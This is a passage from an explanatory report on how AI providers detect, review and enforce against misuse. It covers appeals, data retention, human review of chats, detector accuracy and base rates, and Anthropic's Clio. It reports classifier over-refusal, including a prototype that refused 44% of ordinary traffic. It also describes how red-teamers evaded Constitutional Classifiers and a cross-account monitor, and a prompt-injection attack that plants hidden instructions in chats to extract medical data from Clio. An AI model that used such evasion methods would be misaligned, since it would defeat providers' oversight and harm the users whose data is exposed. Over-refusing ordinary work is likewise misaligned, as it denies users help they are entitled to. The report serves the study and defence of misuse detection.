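OpenAI says it "may" notify users of an enforcement action and give details and reasons. A user who disagrees can email the company or contact its support desk, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. In its report for 2024, it said a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. It also warns that people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting plainly unfounded notices, may face action themselves.

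A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling out a form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. The user can also delete the account or export its data from the same screen, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused a whole organization, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent product launch.

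Suppose OpenAI had banned the bank's trainer by mistake. She could appeal and provide information missing from her chats, such as proof of her employer and the course outline. But she would need to know which conversation led to the ban, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI gives reasons or only "may" give them. At both companies, appeals go to the company's own staff.

### Verified access for security and biology researchers

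Some professionals need help that providers would refuse to most people. A consultant testing a hospital's network may need the same attack code as someone who wants to hold its records for ransom, and providers can't distinguish the two by the request alone. They therefore sometimes check who is asking before deciding what the model may do.

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those additional safeguards, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts it to approved partners. Under a related arrangement, Microsoft customers register for permission to modify Azure's content filters or abuse monitoring.

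Programs like these let a defender find a weakness before an attacker does, without making the same help available to everyone.

The main weakness of vetting is that the person who applied may not be the one who later uses the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials. A vetted account could also become a relay for strangers, like the one behind the poxvirus application. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring its approved partners. It retains conversations with Mythos for at least 30 days, and the temporary exemption it offers some businesses covers only Fable.

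Vetting may also shut out capable people who lack a recognized employer. An independent security researcher can have the same legitimate need as a bank's security team but far fewer documents to prove it.

### Business data that the provider does not keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. In return, OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring their own users follow its policies.

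Under zero data retention, Anthropic discards the text but keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator might therefore see that an account had triggered a fraud classifier forty times, but could not read the messages to tell whether they came from a criminal or a fraud-prevention team. Because American law requires OpenAI to report child abuse images, it keeps any image that its scanner flags for manual review, even if the customer's contract provides for zero data retention.

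On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days, even for customers who used Claude through another company's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to agree explicitly that it may retain their data and share it with the model's provider before they can use certain models.

Many businesses objected. A law firm cannot freely let an outsider store privileged documents, and banks and hospitals have similar duties. On August 19, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

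Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default. It lets only eligible customers use Fable without retention, as a temporary measure until the new system is ready. Willing (2026) describes this as Anthropic backing away under pressure from customers, but the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

In both systems, the conversations can stay in storage the customer controls and software searches them for patterns that no single message would reveal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the kind of case OpenAI has in mind, in which a series of requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

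The systems differ in who learns about suspected misuse. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to act. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant text. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them, and Anthropic does not require any of its employees to do so.

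Anthropic's arrangement works well for a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It would work very badly for the dating-app studio in China, because the warning would go to the people running the scheme. The risk is smaller if Anthropic accepts only customers it has good reason to trust, and the ones it names are mostly large, heavily regulated companies. But the arrangement then depends on vetting, which has its own weaknesses.

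OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then store flagged content and have people read it. But it must notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or go elsewhere.

### Other companies' products, private copies and social media

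When another company builds the product, the provider may be unable to tell which messages came from the same user, even if it keeps every message. Suppose the bank impersonator uses a business-writing app that runs on OpenAI's API. OpenAI could flag his phone script, but perhaps only the app's maker would know that the same man had requested the text message two days earlier. If he ran a private copy of a model, none of these detection and enforcement steps would apply to him.

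Whatever route he takes, he commits the fraud somewhere else. When people post content publicly, a social media platform has the next chance to intervene.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 explained how they govern AI-generated material. The other 13 did not, though their general rules still applied. The most common approach, used by 25 platforms, was to extend existing rules to AI content, so that a fake profile counts as impersonation whether or not its owner used AI to make it. Eighteen platforms asked users to disclose AI content or labeled it themselves, and five restricted AI content that would otherwise have been acceptable.

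Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms, and their definitions conflict. TikTok includes images, video and audio that AI has modified, while Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only works in which AI did all or most of the production. A photograph lightly retouched with AI could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

These rules would do little about the bank impersonator or the romance scammers, who have no reason to disclose that a chatbot wrote their messages and who send them privately. Neither WhatsApp nor Telegram was among the 40 platforms studied. The study also relies on what platforms say they do, and Gao and colleagues warn that practice may differ. X was one of the nine platforms with a definition, about half a year before Grok began producing large numbers of sexualized images there.

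### The dispute over people reading chats

Human review means that a stranger may read a conversation that the user thought was private. Some reviewers read conversations to improve the model rather than to catch offenders. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to train the model to flatter users less. Several lawsuits link such flattery to suicides. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

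The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that some sensitive details get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Hiding usernames therefore offers limited protection to someone who has mentioned an unusual illness and a small town.

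In the same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Consent is the strongest part of the objection. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and some would surely write less if they expected someone to read it. When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that European law is against OpenAI here, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that an organization must tell people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

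The lawsuit, as summarized, is not specifically about enforcement, where the reasons for reading chats are different. Flags narrow down whose conversations reviewers open, and the purpose is to protect possible victims. But enforcement review can also be more intrusive. A reviewer may go through weeks of someone's behavior and then close the account or escalate the case, while a contractor rating an answer makes no decision about the person who asked.

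Both companies say they limit what reviewers can do. OpenAI describes restricted access, secure systems and confidentiality duties. Anthropic gives more detail on the conversations it retains under its June policy. It says that employees cannot read them by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a log those reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic made this promise to businesses that had lost zero retention, and separate terms cover its ordinary subscribers. Outsiders cannot confirm from these descriptions that either company keeps to its limits.

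Removing people from the process would protect privacy but reduce accuracy. Anthropic says that human review of a flag adds value "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Large businesses can now get both privacy and human judgment by having their own staff read the flagged chats. People with ordinary ChatGPT accounts cannot, because Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer plans. If software wrongly flags one of them for fraud, the stranger who reads the chat may be the only person who can notice the mistake before the user is banned.

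## Laboratory tests of detectors and the effect of base rates

The number of innocent people a detector flags depends on how accurate it is and how rare misuse is. Researchers can measure accuracy in a laboratory by labeling a set of conversations as harmful or harmless, running the detector on them and comparing its flags with the labels. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

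Most detectors score each conversation, so somebody has to choose the score above which a conversation is flagged. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that Reflection AI built to catch people using its model for hacking. One test set contained 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about computer security. With a strict threshold, the detector caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. A looser threshold raised those rates to 78.7% and 5.7%.

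The better setting depends on what happens after the detector flags a conversation. A provider can tolerate many false flags if each one only triggers a second, more careful check, but not if each one closes an account. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall.

A labeled test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Companies therefore also pay people to invent new ones.

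### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind on a system meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. A language model generated examples of both, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply while Claude is generating it and can cut it off partway.

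The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Such a jailbreak is especially dangerous because an untrained person would need help with many steps. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, with higher payments for getting the model to answer more of ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

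The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the prototype detector. None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though more than 30 succeeded on the easiest one. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product but also harder to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version. They trained smaller models on a much wider range of harmless content and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits on several collections of ordinary requests. In an automated test on questions about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased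 the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results describe two different systems, so combining them into one success story would be misleading. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which was unusable. The usable version was tested on a fixed set of attacks that nobody adjusted after seeing which ones failed.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that testers had got past the earlier design by disguising the question or the answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. The new classifiers therefore read the answer together with the question. To save money, the final system starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally as it generates text. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system refuses if their combined score is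 too high.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted a flaw as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
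| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker, because serious flaws are so rare. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 of them. If flaws turn up at random, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better than the old. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing. Expert attackers outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

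The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure measures extra refusals among conversations, while the newer one measures refused queries. In their own comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the new designs refused less than the final one.

### A detector that reads the policy

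Constitutional Classifiers need retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a downloadable reasoning model that classifies content using any written policy a developer supplies. A video game forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise the wording without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. These figures can be much lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies, because a text counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every one of several policies. If there were ten policies, and a model was right 93% of the time on each and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all ten right only about 48% of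 the time.

OpenAI does not report the number of policies, so readers cannot convert the score into an error rate for a single rule. The score is more useful for comparing models. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, while the general-purpose model underlying the larger public version scored 32.5%.

Both versions had F1 scores of about 79% to 83% on two public test sets. F1 is an average of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are misuse) that drops sharply if either is low. Precision depends heavily on how much misuse the test set contains, as the arithmetic below shows, so an F1 score from one mix of traffic is a poor guide to the score on another.

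OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. This reasoning also takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers with high recall first, and uses Safety Reasoner only on what they flag. Anthropic's final system likewise runs a check that needs little computing on everything, and a more compute-intensive one on a small remainder.

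### Detection across conversations and accounts

The bank impersonator described earlier spread his requests over three chats, and a detector that classifies each message separately would probably have missed him. Several experiments in 2026 tested detectors that analyze more than one message.

For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some of them, the user had divided a harmful goal into steps that looked harmless. The researchers tried 17 detector set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. In the main results, most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the divided tasks.

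The researchers then asked whether the first flag came at a useful moment, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. In the best set-up it did so in about half the harmful transcripts, and in the worst, in 14%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer who opens the case at that point finds little that would justify a ban, and a system that automatically halts the agent on such flags would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

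Pramod and colleagues also made versions in which the model refused as soon as the request turned harmful. Even detectors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these, depending on which model did the judging. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An enforcement team looking for users who break the rules might reasonably count them as correct, since a usage policy can forbid the request itself and a run of refused requests is evidence of what the user wants.

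Looking at a whole account helps when someone divides a task between separate sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this on 336 simulated user histories. A detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. The paper's own detector uses a checklist, written by experts, of the parts that each kind of attack requires. It records which parts the user has obtained in each session and flags the user when the total across sessions is high enough. Its recall was 75%. The method works only for attacks that an expert has broken down into parts, and the test assumed that the user kept to one account and did not adapt.

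Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to detect people who spread a task over many accounts. Their detector groups similar requests from different users. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together. The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic and compared this detector with one that checks each conversation separately.

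When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new detector caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary detector caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new detector caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, each while refusing about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

Even that last rate can produce many mistaken refusals when harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Brown and colleagues give the example of 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the detector would refuse about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it stopped all 272 harmful ones, most of its refusals would be mistakes. On a real service, misuse may be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

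### Why most flags can be wrong

A provider that receives a flag wants to know how likely it is that the user broke a rule. This probability is the detector's precision, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are misusing the service, as well as on the detector's recall and false positive rate.

Call the base rate b, recall r and the false positive rate f. In a service with N accounts, bN accounts belong to misusers and the detector flags r of them, which gives bNr correct flags. The other (1 − b)N accounts are innocent and the detector flags f of those, which gives (1 − b)Nf false flags. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

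precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is misusing it. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Human reviewers then check every flagged account. They confirm 90% of the misusers among them and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent people.

| Stage | Misusers | Other people | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.01% |
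| After the detector | 9,500 | about 100,000 | about 9% |
| After human review | 8,550 | about 2,000 | about 81% |

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent accounts, yet about ten out of eleven of its flags are false. Innocent accounts outnumber misusers' accounts by nearly 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent accounts produces more flags than catching nearly every misuser.

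Human review fixes most of this problem. If the provider bans everyone whom the reviewers confirm as misusers, about 2,000 innocent people lose their accounts. But 1,450 misusers escape, because the detector misses 500 and the reviewers clear another 950. The reviewers also have to examine nearly 110,000 accounts, which takes more than 18,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Odds make it easier to see what each check contributes. A positive result from a check multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by the check's recall divided by its false positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The detector multiplies them by 950 (95% divided by 0.1%), to about 1 to 10.5. Review multiplies them by another 45 (90% divided by 2%), to about 4.3 to 1.

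Halving the detector's false positive rate would raise its precision from 8.7% to 16%, while raising its recall from 95% to 100% would increase precision only to 9.1%. Better recall still matters to the victims of the 500 misusers the detector misses, but it does very little for people who are wrongly flagged.

Changing the base rate has an even larger effect. The detector and the reviewers are the same in every row of this table.

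| Share of accounts misusing the service | Precision after the detector | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 30% |

A provider might therefore get good results for a common violation and poor results for a rare one, even if its detectors for the two are equally good. The rarest kinds of misuse, such as planning a mass killing, are often the ones the provider most wants to catch.

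*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that detection usually aims for recall, and review then shifts the emphasis to precision. This order makes sense because a reviewer can clear an innocent person who was flagged, but cannot find a misuser whose account was never flagged.

Precision measured in a laboratory can be badly misleading for the same reason. Isak and Dressman report a precision of 96.2% for the detector that judged sessions separately. They used a balanced test set, and their figures fit exactly if it contained 168 attack histories and 168 harmless ones, and the detector made 75 correct flags and 3 false ones. Three false flags among 168 harmless histories is a false positive rate of about 1.8%. If 1 user in 10,000 were an attacker, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.25%, or one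 correct flag in 400. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three false flags, but no plausible correction would bring it near 96%.

Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because misuse is much more common in a test set built to study it than in real use. They report recall at a fixed false positive rate instead, and a provider can combine those two numbers with its own base rate of misuse.

False positive rates also depend on whether they are counted per query or per account. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of queries, which is lower than the 0.1% in the worked example, but that example counts accounts, and one account may send many queries. If refusals fell at random, an honest user who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice refusals probably cluster, so most users would see none and a few would see many. A provider that investigated every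 account with at least one refusal would have a far higher false positive rate than 0.05%.

### When the detector and the reviewer make the same mistake

The 81% figure assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that a reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent person whom the detector flagged than one chosen at random. This is optimistic because the innocent people whom the detector flags are those whose conversations resemble misuse, such as the bank's trainer who asks for a scammer's phone script. The same resemblance can fool a reviewer.

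If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the innocent people in the queue instead of 2%, about 20,000 innocent people would lose their accounts, and precision after review would fall from 81% to 30% with the same detector. Those reviewers might still wrongly confirm only 2% of innocent people in a test that used randomly chosen accounts. To measure how well its review works, a provider has to test reviewers on cases that the detector has flagged.

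Shared judgment can also help, because the misusers whom a detector catches are probably the more blatant ones, which are easier for a reviewer to confirm. If reviewers confirmed 98% of the flagged misusers instead of 90%, they would catch 9,310 instead of 8,550, but they would still miss the 500 whom the detector didn't flag.

A second check adds most when it uses different evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two ordinary classifiers on a collection of attacks. The larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier, although the two classifiers together cost more to run. The researchers trained all three for the same task, so the advantage seems to come from the probe's access to Claude's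 internal computations.

The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. A reviewer who sees only the flagged message has the same evidence as the detector and may well repeat its mistake, but might correct it if able to read the trainer's slides and quiz.

Adding a second language model may help less than adding a person. Kath and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which models with safety-oriented training consistently labeled too much text as abusive across several datasets and prompt wordings. Other studies in the survey found that models flag harmless discussions of historical violence or medical terms. If two models share this tendency, the second will approve many of the first one's errors.

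### From the test set to real traffic

The worked example uses a single false positive rate, but a real detector's rate depends on the sessions it monitors. Alfano and colleagues ran the same detector, at their looser threshold, on two test sets. It flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the main test, which included many borderline ones, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. In the worked example, a similar tenfold rise in the false positive rate, from 0.1% to 1%, would reduce the detector's precision from 9% to less than 1%.

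An average error rate also hides differences between groups of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A rate of 0.38% across all conversations may be trivial for most users but a constant nuisance for a chemistry student.

Detectors trained on one kind of text can fail on another. According to Kath and colleagues, models trained on abusive social media posts did poorly on chatbot conversations, where the problem is more often a subtle attempt to manipulate the model than an open insult. Performance can also change over time. The survey cites a 2023 study by Pozzobon in which the Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, gave scores that differed significantly between periods, enough to change how the tested models ranked. A provider that measures its error rates only at launch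 may soon be relying on outdated numbers.

Every rate in this section also depends on the labels people assigned. Kath and colleagues describe research in which people agreed only moderately about whether subtly hostile statements were harmful, and another study in which people's answers varied with their psychological traits. When two careful people disagree about a conversation, a detector marked wrong may only have matched the judgment of the person whose label wasn't used.

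Many of the newer tests use language models as labelers, which is cheaper but doesn't settle such disagreements. Pramod and colleagues had different models mark the message where harm began in a transcript. On 40 transcripts that were labeled twice, the models chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. Exact agreement is a demanding standard, because two labelers may agree that a conversation is harmful but differ by one message on where the harm starts. Still, the disagreement makes the results on timing less certain.

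Alfano and colleagues labeled each part of a conversation using a language model that worked through a series of policy questions. When different lines of reasoning led to different answers, they left that part unlabeled and excluded it from the scoring. This is sensible for training, but it removes many of the cases that people would find hardest to judge, so real traffic will probably be harder than the test. A detector and the model that labels its test set may also miss the same attacks. The test would then count each missed attack as a harmless conversation that the detector was right not to flag.

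Misusers adapt to detectors, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Reflection AI's model and found that their detector would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacks came from an automated system that had never faced the detector or learned which attempts it would flag. The result is therefore good evidence about existing attacks but weak evidence about what an attacker would try next.

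Brown and colleagues gave six testers full knowledge of their detector and two months to test it. The testers found that changes in wording could scatter related requests among different groups and delay review, so the researchers changed the design. The test was harsher than real life in one respect, because most criminals could not see a detector's scores, but six testers cannot try everything that thousands of motivated people might.

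Paid testers also pursue the prize, which may differ from what a criminal wants. The most successful reports against Anthropic's prototype mostly exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggested, which makes the defense look weaker than it was. The payment rule makes it look stronger, because testers were paid once they reached half the detail of an unguarded model and so had little reason to look for anything better.

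Most of these experiments also count a flag as a successful intervention. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point during the model's answer. This is fair for a system that cuts off the reply automatically, provided the cutoff works. During testing of the prototype, a software error briefly let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after a flag. As a result, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, even though the classifier had flagged the content correctly.

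The gap between detection and prevention can be much larger when humans review the flagged accounts. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example have time for only 20,000 of the nearly 110,000 flagged accounts and choose them at random. They would confirm about 1,560 misusers instead of 8,550, though the detector's recall would still be 95%. Reviewing the highest-scoring accounts first would probably catch more misusers, but those the reviewers didn't reach would keep their accounts.

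## What usage data and investigations show about real misuse

Evidence about real misuse of chatbots comes mainly from collections of press reports and from providers, who analyze their users' conversations and investigate particular offenders. Laboratory tests reveal little about how people actually use chatbots.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Providers receive far more messages than their staff could read. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarize conversations in bulk (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

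Suppose someone asks Claude for search keywords about garden sheds. A model that has been told to leave out anything private first summarizes the request in one sentence. Software then converts the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means groups the embeddings by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group center and then moving each center to the average of its members. The shed request would probably be grouped with other requests for keywords.

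Next, Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad group such as "writing" and work down to narrower ones. The analyst sees descriptions and percentages, but not the chats. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

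To check Clio's results, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio matched 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions.

The 94% figure is good evidence that Clio can sort chats by topic, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize misuse, because a scammer and a novelist may both ask for a love letter. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends. They also say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns that many conversations share.

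The results also depend on how an analyst words the question. In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. Because the researchers could not read the chats, they first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A category called "hacking help" could similarly consist mostly of requests from students, and an outside researcher could not easily tell.

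Anthropic limited the pilot to people with personal accounts, excluding business and API customers, so a scam run through the API, as part of "Date Bait" was at OpenAI, would not have appeared in the data.

### Clio as an enforcement tool

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for offenders, it turns off some privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and allows a few authorized employees to trace results back to accounts. Those employees can then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups.

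Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal coordination between accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators concluded that somebody was running the accounts together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for a single explicit chat, but it banned these because they were coordinated.

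Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 American elections, when many people feared that chatbots would flood voters with false stories. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing material for a candidate, which its policy forbids. This suggests that crude deception was not common on Claude, but a propagandist who asked for one plausible article at a time could easily have gone unnoticed.

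A third use is finding mistakes in other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two generally agreed across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect), but the disagreements revealed classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

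The comparison would miss any error that Claude and the classifiers share, but it is an easy way to find groups of innocent users who keep triggering a detector. A provider could hardly find these groups by reading random chats.

When a study with Anthropic Insights finds a category of rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The company told the outside researchers about most of these categories but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards.

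There is some dispute about how private Clio is. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They planted chats that resembled a target's chat and contained hidden instructions for the summarizing model. They then looked for the target's illness in the published descriptions. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targets' chats, and were almost never wrong when they claimed success.

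The medical chats were artificial, and the attack reached fewer of them when Clio processed many more conversations at once. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. An outside privacy audit of the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that publishing results from outside studies gives people a reason to attempt such an attack. They have a good point, because an audit of finished descriptions cannot rule out an attack that begins before the descriptions are written.

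### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI has published a different kind of aggregate figure, covering users who may be in danger but have mostly broken no rule. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on October 27, describes changes the company made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The Star (2025) and TechBriefly (2025) reported the main estimates. The numbers of people below are based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

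| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

OpenAI gave a figure close to 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT as well.

These estimates are based on what people write, and OpenAI did not examine or diagnose anyone. It called the conversations extremely rare and hard to measure. As with rare misuse, small error rates can badly distort the total. If a detector wrongly marked one ordinary user in 1,000, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%, and the real number of people showing signs of suicidal planning would be about 400,000 rather than 1.2 million. If it made no such mistakes but missed half the people showing these signs, the real number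 would be 2.4 million.

A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year, because the same million people might return every week or a different million might appear each time. The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many people are suicidal at any given time and some of them will talk to a service that hundreds of millions use. Finding out whether the chatbot contributes would require following users over time or comparing them with similar people who don't use it.

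Over a million people may be at risk each week, which makes the problem large enough to design for. Banning them would be absurd, so most of the response has to come from the model. OpenAI says its changes to the model reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In expert evaluations, the reduction compared with an older model was 39% to 52%. Even an 80% reduction leaves many poor answers at this scale.

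### What incident databases count

People outside the companies cannot run Clio at will, so many rely on public reports. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024), an early attempt to study these reports systematically, analyzed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In most, people used widely available features, for example to imitate a real person's face or voice. Few incidents required a sophisticated attack on a model.

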